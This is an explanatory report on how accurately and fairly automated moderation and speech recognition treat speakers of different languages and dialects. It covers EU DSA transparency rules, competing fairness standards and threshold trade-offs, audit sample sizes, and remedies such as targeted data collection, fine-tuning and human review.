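
Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. Under Article 42, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by the 24 official languages of the member states. Neither article requires reporting by accent or dialect. Arabic and Turkish are not official EU languages, so platforms do not have to report how well their filters work for the millions of Europeans who speak them.

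*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system. Reporting audio separately from text, images and video is optional. Platforms should also describe how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories, but only "where possible". The rules fit uploaded videos better than live voice because they refer to "automatically removed content", and there is usually nothing left to remove by the time a voice filter reacts.

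If an item contains several languages, the platform counts it under the main language of the part that broke the rules, or under both if they are equally involved. A Spanish insult in an English sentence therefore counts as Spanish. A filter that failed mainly on code-switching could still have good figures for both languages if mixed speech made up a small share of each language's total.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that the rules don't specify what platforms should calculate accuracy from, or require them to set a target. A platform could have people recheck a sample of its decisions, or it could count every decision not overturned on appeal as correct. The second method takes almost no work but hides errors against people who don't appeal. Suppose a filter wrongly penalizes 100 speakers of each of two dialects. If 40 of one group appeal successfully and only 10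 of the other, the second group will seem to have suffered a quarter as many errors.

The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, and X for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave none by language or country. In one place the paper lists LinkedIn as reporting figures for 22 languages, and in another as reporting by country. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures because one country can have several languages. Belgium, for example, has three official languages.

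The figures are hard to interpret. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content but a recall of only 0.15%, and Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% with a recall of 52%. Accuracy counts every harmless item the software leaves alone as a correct decision, so it is nearly always high when violations are rare. On Roblox's English test set, a filter that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have calculated it in an unusual way. None of the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues compiled separates speech from other content, so they don't show how well any platform moderates speech.

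Roblox will soon have to report by language as well, because the Commission designated it a very large platform on 31 August. Roblox estimated that it had 48 million monthly users in the EU in early 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for complying with the stricter rules, while MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November 2026. The voice classifier's list includes 18 of the 24 official languages, leaving out Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese and Slovenian. Because separate figures for audio are optional, Roblox could combine voice with written chat in its report, which would disclose less about speech in each language than its model card already does.

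## What equal treatment would mean and how to measure it

Roblox set its thresholds to give the same false positive rate in every language, which is one definition of equal treatment. As a result, recall was much lower in Czech than in Polish. Roblox could have equalized recall instead, but then the false positive rates would have differed. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness, mostly for decisions about criminal defendants or patients. A platform can apply any of them to voice moderation, but it usually can't satisfy them all.

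### Five standards

For two groups of speakers, A and B, the main standards are:

- One threshold for all: the system flags a clip at the same score whoever is speaking.
- Equal false positive rates: the system flags the same share of harmless clips in both groups.
- Equal recall: the system catches the same share of violations in both groups.
- Equal precision: the same share of flagged clips are violations in both groups.
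- Best possible service for the worst-served group: of all the systems and thresholds available, the platform chooses the one under which the worse-off group does best, even if a gap remains.

Equal precision and equal false positive rates are easy to confuse because both concern false flags. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains the difference using the example of a prison. Precision depends on the share of prisoners who are innocent, while the false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are in prison. A player who breaks no rules cares about the false positive rate, which is their risk of a warning. A moderator reviewing flagged clips is more likely to notice low precision.

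Recall mainly protects the listener. If the system misses threats in Patois, it fails the people whom Patois speakers threaten. Many of those people will speak Patois too, but an audit that sorts clips only by the speaker's dialect can't show whom the system failed to protect.

### Why the standards conflict

Equal recall and equal false positive rates produce unequal precision when violations are more common in one group. Real violation rates can differ a lot. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label tweets from a single day in September 2022. They found that 0.60% of French tweets were hateful, compared with 0.11% of Portuguese ones. Suppose a text filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% in both languages. For every 100,000 tweets, it would produce these results:

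| | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 600 | 110 |
| Hateful tweets caught | 480 | 88 |
| Other tweets flagged | 994 | 999 |
| Precision | 33% | 8% |

The filter treats individual tweets identically in the two languages, but a Portuguese flag is much less likely to be correct. A formula from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows what equal precision would require. With *v* again as the share of violations, *R* as recall, *P* as precision and *F* as the false positive rate,

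F = v / (1 − v) × (1 − P) / P × R

Portuguese's false positive rate would have to fall to 0.18%, less than a fifth of the French rate, to reach 33% precision with the same recall.

Chouldechova derived the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high risk as white defendants who did not. The company that made COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so ratings with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. The only exceptions are when the predicted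 outcome is equally common in both groups or the software makes no mistakes.

The measured violation rate may be wrong, because it depends on who labelled the clips. Sap and colleagues found that annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they were told the dialect. If annotators wrongly label harmless AAE as abuse, AAE speakers will seem to break the rules more often, and a filter that repeats the annotators' mistakes will seem precise. People who know the dialect need to check the labels before a platform uses a higher violation rate to explain a higher rate of flags.

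A platform could avoid estimating violation rates by flagging the same share of every group's clips. Lin and colleagues call this demographic parity and note that a useful classifier can't achieve both it and equal error rates if violation rates differ between groups. Demographic parity is poorly suited to moderation because a platform would have to ignore some abuse, or flag harmless speech, to equalize the shares.

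### What a threshold can fix

The standards can also conflict when violations are equally common, if the model is worse at separating violations from harmless clips for one group. Suppose 2% of clips in each group are violations, and that scores for harmless clips and for violations each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Group A's harmless clips average 0 and its violations average 3. Group B's harmless clips average 0.5, perhaps because some of its ordinary grammar is scored as if it were abuse, and its violations average 2.5.

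If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then at threshold *t*

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t − average harmless score)

recall = 1 − Φ(t − average violation score)

With a threshold of 2.33, group A has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%, and its precision is 61%. The table shows the threshold that each standard would require for group B if group A's stayed at 2.33:

| Standard | B's threshold | B's false positive rate | B's recall | B's precision |
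|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 2.33 | 3.4% | 57% | 26% |
| Equal false positive rates | 2.83 | 1.0% | 37% | 43% |
| Equal recall | 1.83 | 9.2% | 75% | 14% |
| Equal precision | 3.25 | 0.3% | 23% | 61% |

With a shared threshold, group B has more than three times the false flags and less protection. Raising its threshold until false flags fall to 1% cuts its recall from 57% to 37%. Lowering it until recall reaches 75% means flagging nearly one harmless clip in ten.

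No threshold gives group B the same results as group A, because group B's average scores for harmless clips and violations are only 2 points apart, while group A's are 3 apart. If group B's violations averaged 3.5 instead, a threshold of 2.83 would give it a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. A separate threshold can therefore correct scores that are too high or too low for a whole group. But when the model separates harmless clips from violations poorly, a separate threshold can reduce false positives only by missing more violations, or the reverse.

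Toxicity scores can be too high for a whole language. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues scored tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with Google's Perspective. The median score was 0.132 for German tweets and 0.012 for their English translations. Translating Italian tweets hardly changed their scores, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the drop. On average, a platform would have moderated four times as many tweets and users if it had scored the German originals instead of the translations. A higher threshold for German could have removed much of that difference if Perspective separated toxic from harmless tweets as well in German as in English.

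Poor separation between violating and acceptable speech is harder to fix than a badly chosen threshold. Tonneau and colleagues tested the best available text classifier for each of eight languages and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of them. The classifiers performed particularly poorly in the non-European languages.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues for keeping one threshold even when error rates differ between groups, because it holds everyone to the same standard. According to the paper, those differences reveal more about how risk is distributed in each group than about the quality of the decisions. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

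The argument for one threshold depends on calibration, meaning that a given score indicates the same probability of a violation in every group. The scores in the example are not calibrated. A clip that scores exactly 2.33 has about a 20% chance of being a violation if it comes from group A but only about 10% if it comes from group B, so one threshold would flag group B on weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues cite a study of speaker verification, which checks a person's identity by voice, in which calibration became much worse for underrepresented accents even though the system told speakers apart about as well. Voice moderation could have the same problem, but that would need testing.

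Better models reduce the conflict. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, a more accurate classifier departs less from the single-threshold standard, both overall and within each group.

### Choosing a standard

The right standard depends partly on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. By that reasoning, a platform should favour equal rates of missed cases when a flag only sends a clip to a moderator, and equal false positive rates when it mutes the player automatically. Relying on a moderator works only if they understand the dialect, because one who doesn't know Patois, for example, may confirm a false flag.

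Equalized odds, the standard that requires both error rates to be equal across groups, can make things worse for one group without helping the other. In the example, if group B has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 37%, matching both rates would mean letting through half of the violations the system now catches in group A. Philosophers call this levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* criticizes fairness methods that do it by default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) acknowledges that the worst-served group limits how well such a system can perform, but counts this as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to build a model that works for everyone.

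Giving the worst-served group the best possible service avoids levelling down, but the platform must first decide how bad each error is. Suppose it counts one missed violation as equal to five false flags. For 10,000 clips, the lowest total harm it can achieve for group B is then equivalent to about 714 false flags, at a threshold of 2.64. For group A, the lowest is about 346. The platform has no reason to make its service worse for group A, and further changes to the threshold can't help group B. To reduce the harm to group B further, the platform needs a model that is more accurate on group B's speech.

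The answer also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. A platform that considers a wrongful mute nearly as bad as a missed insult would choose a higher threshold for group B, while one that worries most about threats to children would choose a lower one. Statistics can't determine these weights, but publishing the weights would let players object to them.

### A test in eleven languages

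Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open text filters distinguish harmful from harmless speech, using short written sentences in eleven languages. The filters were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, and three guard models, which are language models built to judge whether requests to a chatbot are safe. The guard models were PolyGuard and a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard.

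The hateful sentences contained no slurs or swear words, so a system couldn't rely on obvious vocabulary to detect them. The harmless ones resembled hate speech but had a different purpose, such as quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The researchers paired hateful sentences with harmless ones and measured the share of pairs in which a system scored the hateful sentence higher. Guessing would give 0.5. The word list gives no scores, so they averaged its accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. They compared the results with the same average for individual native speakers.

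In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and three systems in French, where the annotators themselves had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences as hateful.

The more capable models scored higher on average, but their scores varied more across languages. In nine of the languages, the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for its larger version and 0.33 for PolyGuard. These are only three models, and PolyGuard differs from the others in more than capability, so the pattern may not hold for filters in general.

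The results for the larger Qwen3Guard show why an audit needs to report both kinds of error:

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 19.9% | 77.1% |

Auditors who counted only false flags would conclude that the model treats Hindi speakers best, although it misses more than three quarters of the hate in their language. The word list was an extreme case. It flagged no Hindi sentences, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script. A cascade could have the same problem if its ASR wrote Hindi in one script and its filter was built for another.

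These false positive rates are far higher than they would be in everyday conversation because the harmless sentences were deliberately difficult. The three guard models were also used outside their intended task. Sabadin and colleagues tested no speech, dialects or low-resource languages, and they say this omission probably makes the disparities look smaller than they are.

The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq AB, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding is its co-founder and chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser. They disclose these roles and tested no commercial products, but they would benefit if platforms accepted their view that filters should classify messages by what they do, not by the words they contain.

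### Do both harms have one cause?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that false flags and missed violations have the same cause. They start from the claim that current filters decide mainly from vocabulary and other surface features. The 51 poor results support this claim, but a filter could also fail because it is weak in the language itself, which seems likely for Arabic and Hindi. The larger models' scores of around 0.8 in the other nine languages suggest that they can often identify what a sentence is being used to do.

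The next premise is that such a filter misclassifies ordinary speech in an underrepresented dialect as abuse, and so flags it too often. This fits much of the evidence on African American English, but it doesn't hold for every dialect. One image-request filter flagged harmless requests in Patois half as often as those in Mainstream US English.

The choice of test sentences can also exaggerate the effect of naming a group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared matched sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. Eight of GLM's 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Matching isolates the effect of naming a group, but it also removes reclaimed slurs, which some people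 use in ordinary speech. The larger gap may be closer to what those people experience.

According to this argument, the filter misses abuse in the same varieties because it takes forms the filter hasn't learned. A simpler explanation is a shortage of training data. Sabadin and colleagues reply that lack of data can't be the whole problem because AAE belongs to English, the best-resourced language. This reply is weak because AAE itself is very rare in training text.

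Sabadin and colleagues conclude from this that false flags and missed abuse tend to affect the same communities. They acknowledge that the evidence comes largely from different populations, since most studies of false flags cover English dialects and most studies of missed abuse cover low-resource languages. Their clearest example of both errors is PolyGuard in Arabic, where it flagged 69% of harmless sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of hateful ones, more than in any language but Hindi.

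According to *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, the 2025 audit *Lost in Moderation* found that five commercial text filters over-moderated content about some groups, including Black and Muslim people, and under-moderated content about others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, matching the sentences removed much of the gap in false flags but not the gap in missed hate, which suggests that the two gaps had at least partly different causes. Both the audit and the matched-sentence study compared the groups that messages were about, not the people who wrote them.

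False flags and missed violations are even less likely to share a single cause in voice moderation. When ASR transcribes "kill you" as "call you", the threat is lost before any filter can judge its vocabulary or purpose. Sabadin and colleagues' advice to check every reduction in false flags for its effect on missed violations is still sound. The threshold example shows why this check is necessary even if the two errors have nothing else in common.

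### How many clips a comparison needs

Reporting the gap between the best- and worst-served groups has a statistical problem. Some group will always come last by chance, and the more groups there are, the further behind it is likely to be. Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests in which every language or dialect had the same true error rate of 10%. The table shows the average gap between best and worst, in percentage points:

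| Cases per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

An audit of ten dialects with 100 clips each would therefore show a gap of about 9 points even if the system treated them all identically. The usual way to calculate a margin of error, resampling the data many times, doesn't solve this. In the simulations, the resulting intervals never included the true gap when it was zero, and when it was 10 points they included it only 64% to 76% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

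The researchers recommend randomly shuffling the results among the groups many times to find out how large a gap chance alone would produce. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Its gap in false flags was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance.

If the usual error rate is 10%, an audit needs about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 percentage points worse. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 800 per group. Missed violations have to be measured on clips that are violations, and false positives on clips that are harmless. If 2% of clips are violations, an auditor would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen clips per dialect to find 200 violations. If only 0.5% are, the auditor would have to label about 40,000. False positive rates are often so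 low that measuring differences between them also requires larger samples. By a standard formula, distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 harmless clips per group.

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* audited a reconstruction of a published classifier for TikTok videos on 790 clips. The largest gap in false flags was between English clips and those whose language the software couldn't identify, but only 46 harmless clips were in the first group and only 12 in the second. The classifier flagged four of the 46 and two of the 12, a gap of 8 points. A test on samples this small had only about an 11% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the classifier was fair.

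The same audit found a clearer difference at an earlier step, where it could use every clip. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of each video's speech transcript and on-screen text. It therefore read 76% of the text from a typical English clip but only 57% from a Vietnamese one, partly because the software splits Vietnamese into more pieces. Whether the lost text changed any decisions is unknown.

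Clips from the same person also count for less than clips from different people. Suppose an auditor has 200 clips, 20 from each of ten speakers, and the correlation between errors on two clips from the same speaker is 0.2. The effective sample size is then

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 42

Lin and colleagues recommend resampling whole speakers instead of single clips when calculating margins of error. Scott and colleagues' study of Washington State had only four speakers per group, and more recordings of the same people would not make up for the lack of other speakers.

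### Who belongs to which group

To compare groups, an auditor must decide which group each speaker belongs to. Platforms often lack this information. Tonneau and colleagues had self-reported locations for only about a quarter of Twitter users, and a location doesn't reveal a speaker's dialect.

Software can guess a speaker's group from the speech, but its mistakes hide differences between groups. Suppose a moderation system flags 2% of harmless clips from one group and 10% from another group of the same size. If the software assigns 30% of each group's clips to the other group, the measured rates will be 4.4% and 7.6%, and the measured gap will be 3.2 percentage points instead of 8. The errors may not be random. An audit that used a language identifier like the one that mislabelled most Indian-accented English would leave most of these speakers out of the English results, which might make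 the filter appear to work well in English.

Leaving out clips that the software can't identify can also hide a disparity. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* kept these clips, 9.4% of its total, as a separate group for that reason.

People who switch languages don't fit neatly into any one group. Suppose a Jamaican player has 100 harmless clips, 70 in English and 30 that mix in Patois. If the system flags 2% of the English clips and 12% of the mixed ones, the player's overall false-flag rate is 5%. If the auditor counts the player as an English speaker, the extra false flags will barely affect the average for English speakers, who are a much larger group. Counting the player as a Patois speaker makes the system seem better at Patois than it is, because most of the clips are in English.

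Sorting clips instead of people solves part of this problem, but a clip like "good game, but mi a go kill yuh" is itself mixed. Putting all mixed clips in one category would combine Spanish-English clips, which good ASR systems transcribe well, with Yoruba-English clips, which they don't. A separate category for each pair of languages soon becomes impractical. Ten languages make 45 pairs, and if 2% of clips were violations, finding 200 violations for each pair would mean labelling about 450,000 clips.

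An auditor could measure how the error rate changes with the amount of dialect or mixing in a clip, as Koenecke and colleagues did with dialect density, instead of using categories. This requires someone who can recognize the features, and a simple count treats every feature as equally important. Lin and colleagues also describe comparing results between individual speakers, which can reveal people a system serves badly even when their group's average is good.

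Researchers can also record the same people saying equivalent things in each variety they speak. Ebika did this for Cameroon Pidgin and Camfranglais, though with only one speaker. Comparing each speaker with themselves keeps the voice and microphone the same, and researchers don't have to assign anyone to a single group. But people who switch languages on cue may do it differently from people who switch without thinking during a game.

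## What reduces the gaps, and at what cost

When an audit finds that a filter works badly for some speakers, a platform can change its training recordings, its training method, its labels or what happens after a flag. Nearly all measurements of these remedies come from speech recognition, so their effect on moderation has to be inferred. A remedy also has to reduce both false flags and missed violations.

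### Finding the missing speech

In 2023, Google researchers used a dialect classifier to find African American English (AAE) in voice searches with no dialect labels. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* describes how they trained the classifier on roughly 40 hours of AAE from interviews and YouTube, with other American speech for contrast. They then ran it on searches from the 70 largest metropolitan areas and from parts of the South where AAE is common. The classifier selected more than 8 million clips, about 1.8% of the untranscribed searches. A larger speech model transcribed the clips, and the researchers used the transcripts to fine-tune a smaller model.

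| Clips used for fine-tuning | Mainstream WER | AAE WER | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| All selected clips | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.5% |
| Southern clips only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |

With all the clips, results improved by half a point for AAE speakers and did not get worse for anyone else. Using only the Southern clips produced the smallest gap, but both groups had more errors than with all the clips. A developer who looked only at the gap would have chosen the less accurate system. On a second test set, drawn from the large cities, the AAE error rate fell only from 6.6% to 6.4%.

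The classifier also selected the test clips, so the results leave out AAE speakers it failed to recognize. It found 95% of the AAE in one sample of 100 clips but only 31% in the full evaluation set. Voice searches may contain little natural AAE. Howard University reports that Black users have learned to change their voices when they talk to voice software, which they have less reason to do with friends in a game.

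In September 2023, Google and Howard University announced a project to record more natural speech, according to Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. The team held events with Black panellists in several cities and invited people to contribute recordings over three weeks. In June 2025, Black America Web (2025) reported that the project had collected 600 hours of African American English (AAE) from 32 states. Howard owns the collection, and Google may use it. At first, Howard is sharing it beyond Google only with historically Black colleges and universities, so a game company can't simply download it. Howard's announcement gives no error rates for systems trained on the recordings.

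A platform with a limited budget can start by collecting data for the groups its system serves worst. Lin and colleagues cite work in which this narrowed the gap between the worst-served group and the others more than adding all the available data did. Mojarad and Tang propose choosing individual utterances by their dialect features, but they have not tested this. Any gain may disappear when the platform changes its software. Metzger and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee developers will use such remedies in the next generation of models.

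### Training for the worst-served accent

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so a model can improve its score by getting better at the accents that dominate the data. One alternative, Group Distributionally Robust Optimization, minimizes the error of whichever group is currently doing worst:

L = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

Here each L is the average training error for one of k accent groups. If three groups have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, only the 0.9 counts until it drops below one of the others.

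Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, combined this objective with ordinary training and two techniques meant to stop a model from relying on misleading patterns. They fine-tuned versions of Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on conversations in 26 accents of English. Each cell shows the average word error rate (WER) across accents, followed by the gap between the best- and worst-served accents in percentage points:

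| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large | 58.3% / 114.0 | 26.7% / 30.1 | 24.1% / 30.8 |
| Whisper Base | 65.5% / 103.6 | 38.7% / 47.9 | 33.7% / 59.8 |
| SeamlessM4T Medium | 67.2% / 42.5 | 40.5% / 50.8 | 29.0% / 29.0 |

For Whisper Large, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on accented speech. The gap was 114 points at first, so the worst-served accent had an error rate of at least 114%. After fine-tuning, the worst rate was at most 57%, because the best-served accent can't have been above the average of 26.7%. Rates over 100% require many added words, so some of the improvement probably came from Whisper no longer repeating or inventing text. The combined method then lowered the average slightly but left the gap unchanged, and for Whisper Base it widened the gap by 12 points. It worked much better for SeamlessM4T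 Medium, although Swain and colleagues say that speakers of Urdu-accented and Indian English did not share in the SeamlessM4T models' gains.

Fine-tuning can help the best-served speakers too. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested voice assistants for financial services on British accents. One system, Nemotron, had a WER of 17.4% for both Scottish and southern English speakers and 19.7% for speakers with other British accents. Fine-tuning cut the average from 18.2% to 16.1% and the spread between groups from 2.3 points to 1.5. By the same reasoning as for Whisper, WER must have fallen by at least 2.1 points for the worst-served group and at least 1.3 for the best-served. With a second system, Parakeet, the spread narrowed from 2.7 points to 1.7 while the average barely changed. Either the gains went to a small group, or higher error rates for other speakers offset some of them.

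The training speech has to resemble the speech the system will process. In *PAREDA* (2026), which uses recordings of research discussions in several accents, Whisper Large had an error rate of 15.4%. Fine-tuning on GLOBE, another collection of accented English, raised it to 16.4%. Further training on the discussions lowered it to 4.9%, though some of that gain may come from learning technical vocabulary rather than accents. Training on one accent at a time generally made the two smallest models worse. A version of Whisper Tiny tuned only on Indian speakers had an error rate of 12.6% on Indian speech, compared with 11.9% for one tuned on all speakers. For the Jamaican player, this suggests collecting Patois from game chat, since the large gains from fine-tuning on Patois songs may not carry over there.

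Some fixes need no retraining. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving Whisper two language labels together improved its transcripts of code-switched speech. They also describe using a language model to correct transcripts, which is riskier. One corrector nearly doubled the error rate for people with a speech disorder by changing words that were already right. A corrector could similarly add errors to AAE transcripts by changing "he be camping that corner" to "he is camping that corner".

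None of these studies ran a moderation filter on the improved transcripts. Better recognition should help a cascade catch threats it now misses, but it could also increase false flags. If the software transcribes reclaimed slurs or "talmbout" correctly, a text filter biased against AAE will have more words to penalize. A platform that improves recognition therefore has to retest its filter on the new transcripts.

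### A handful of examples

A system that judges audio directly needs clips labelled abusive or harmless, which are scarce in most languages. In an April 2026 study, since revised, Sankaran and colleagues tested whether a few examples could adapt CLAP, the sound model described earlier, to the ten Indian languages in ADIMA. For each language, they used between 1 and 50 abusive clips and the same number of harmless ones to train an extra layer that moved clips with the same label closer together and clips with different labels further apart. An ordinary classifier then classified each clip using the adjusted output.

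Seven of the ten languages scored best with no adaptation. Only Bhojpuri clearly improved. Five clips of each type raised its macro-F1 score from 68.9 to 70.5 out of 100, but 50 clips did worse than five. In Odia, five clips of each type lowered the score from 81.5 to 78.2. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that the added layer sometimes learned the quirks of the few clips it was trained on.

The choice of clips also affected the scores. In the first version of the study, Punjabi reached 83.65 with five examples, slightly better than the 83.40 of a model trained on all the labelled data. When the researchers repeated the draw five times, the average was 82.2, and they withdrew the claim. Whisper's audio component, which they tested in place of CLAP, did improve with 50 clips of each type, from an average of 77.1 to 79.2, so the method may depend on the underlying model.

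The final classifier still learned from the full training set, so these results don't show that a platform can manage with 50 labelled clips. For a language with no labels, using labels from related languages looks more promising, since leaving the test language out of the training data barely reduced performance on average. Macro-F1 combines false flags and missed abuse into one score, so the gain for Bhojpuri speakers may reflect a drop in either or both.

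### Labels from people who speak the variety

Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* and warn that annotators unfamiliar with AAE may mislabel its forms or reinforce stereotypes that it is toxic. Lin and colleagues add that outsiders may rewrite a dialect in standard forms or mistranscribe code-switching. Annotators who speak the variety can recognize harmless banter and catch insults that outsiders would miss. Sap and colleagues found that outsiders labeled fewer tweets offensive when told the dialect, but knowing the dialect would not teach them an unfamiliar insult.

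The work is labor-intensive. By the earlier estimate, an auditor may need 10,000 random clips to find 200 violations in one dialect. If three people spend 30 seconds each on every clip, that takes 250 hours, or 2,500 hours for ten dialects. The annotators also have to listen to abuse that may be aimed at their own community. Three speakers may not be enough to settle what a phrase means, because dialects such as AAE vary by region and generation.

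A platform can save time by choosing training clips carefully. Lin and colleagues describe a method from 2012 that picked utterances the software had recognized with low confidence and that also resembled the target accent. It reached the same word error rate with far less transcribed speech than choosing by uncertainty alone. But clips chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often the system errs in ordinary chat, so the platform still needs a random sample for its audit.

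### Changing the decision

Some remedies change how the platform uses the model's scores without changing the model itself. Roblox already sets a threshold for each language. Lin and colleagues report that in speaker verification, separate thresholds for men, women and children of different ages reduced wrongful rejections in the groups that a single threshold had penalized. If a moderation model distinguishes abuse from banter poorly, however, a separate threshold only trades wrongly flagged banter for missed abuse, or the reverse. Setting thresholds by dialect would also require software to guess the dialect of every clip.

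Human review by speakers of the variety is a proposal that could ease this conflict. Take the invented group B from the threshold example, with 200 violations in 10,000 clips. The platform could lower the threshold until the system caught 75% of violations, then have people check all of the roughly 1,050 flagged clips before anyone received a penalty. The outcome depends on how often the reviewers are right:

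| Arrangement | Harmless clips penalized | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold, no review | 3.4% | 57% |
| Lower threshold, reviewers right 95% of the time | 0.5% | 71% |
| Lower threshold, reviewers right 70% of the time | 2.8% | 52% |

Good reviewers would reduce both harms, but reviewers who often misunderstood the dialect would spend nearly nine hours listening, at 30 seconds a clip, and leave group B about where it started. Reviewing clips without lowering the threshold would remove false flags but could not catch abuse that the system never flagged. Someone also has to send each clip to the right reviewer. Reviewers could forward clips they don't understand, which would avoid relying on a language identifier that may mistake an accent for another language.

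Another proposal is to give milder penalties for less certain flags. A clip that scores just above the threshold might lead to a private notice that doesn't count towards a mute, while a very high score would still lead to a mute. This limits the damage from false flags only if they tend to get lower scores. Amazon's software often assigned high confidence to words it misheard in children's videos, and a classifier could do the same with harmless speech in Patois. If real threats in Patois also tend to get middling scores, the people who make them will receive milder penalties and their targets will have less protection than English speakers.

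Appeals can correct the system's high-confidence errors if the player and a reviewer who knows the dialect can both hear the clip. A player who is told only the name of the rule may not remember which joke caused the mute. But an appeal comes after at least part of the penalty, and it helps only people who know how to file one. It also doesn't help the target of a threat that the system missed, so a platform could let people who report abuse request a second review too. Clips on which reviewers overrule the software would then be useful training examples of both wrongful penalties and missed abuse.

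### The privacy objection

Many of these remedies require a platform to know how someone speaks, which can reveal their ethnicity or where they come from. Google's classifier judged dialect from the sound of a voice, and the researchers combined its scores with rough locations to select clips, although the searches were anonymized. A game company that attached a dialect label to each account would hold information that advertisers or the police might want, and some of the labels would be wrong. Appeals and retraining also require recordings that a platform might otherwise delete within days, and players may not have agreed to have their speech stored or their dialect labeled.

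One response is to make the software ignore accent, but that may worsen recognition for the people it is meant to help. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, partly removed the information that distinguished seven accents inside a speech recognizer. The error rate rose by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and 0.6 for Malaysian speakers, while it fell by 0.1 for Americans. These changes are small and come from a test of one older model with 100 clips per accent. Parekh's explanation is that the model uses some of the same information to tell accents apart and to tell speech sounds apart. A similar operation worked well for Kim and colleagues, who needed only to identify the language, not recognize the words.

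Training methods that use no accent labels are more promising. *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR* (2026) did this by adding a training objective that groups related recordings together, which cut the error rate on accents absent from the training data from 10.0% to 7.4%. Methods that used accent information worked well on the accents they were trained on but noticeably worse on new ones. Developers may not need to label users' accents to improve recognition, but they still need to know the accents in their test recordings to find out who has benefited.

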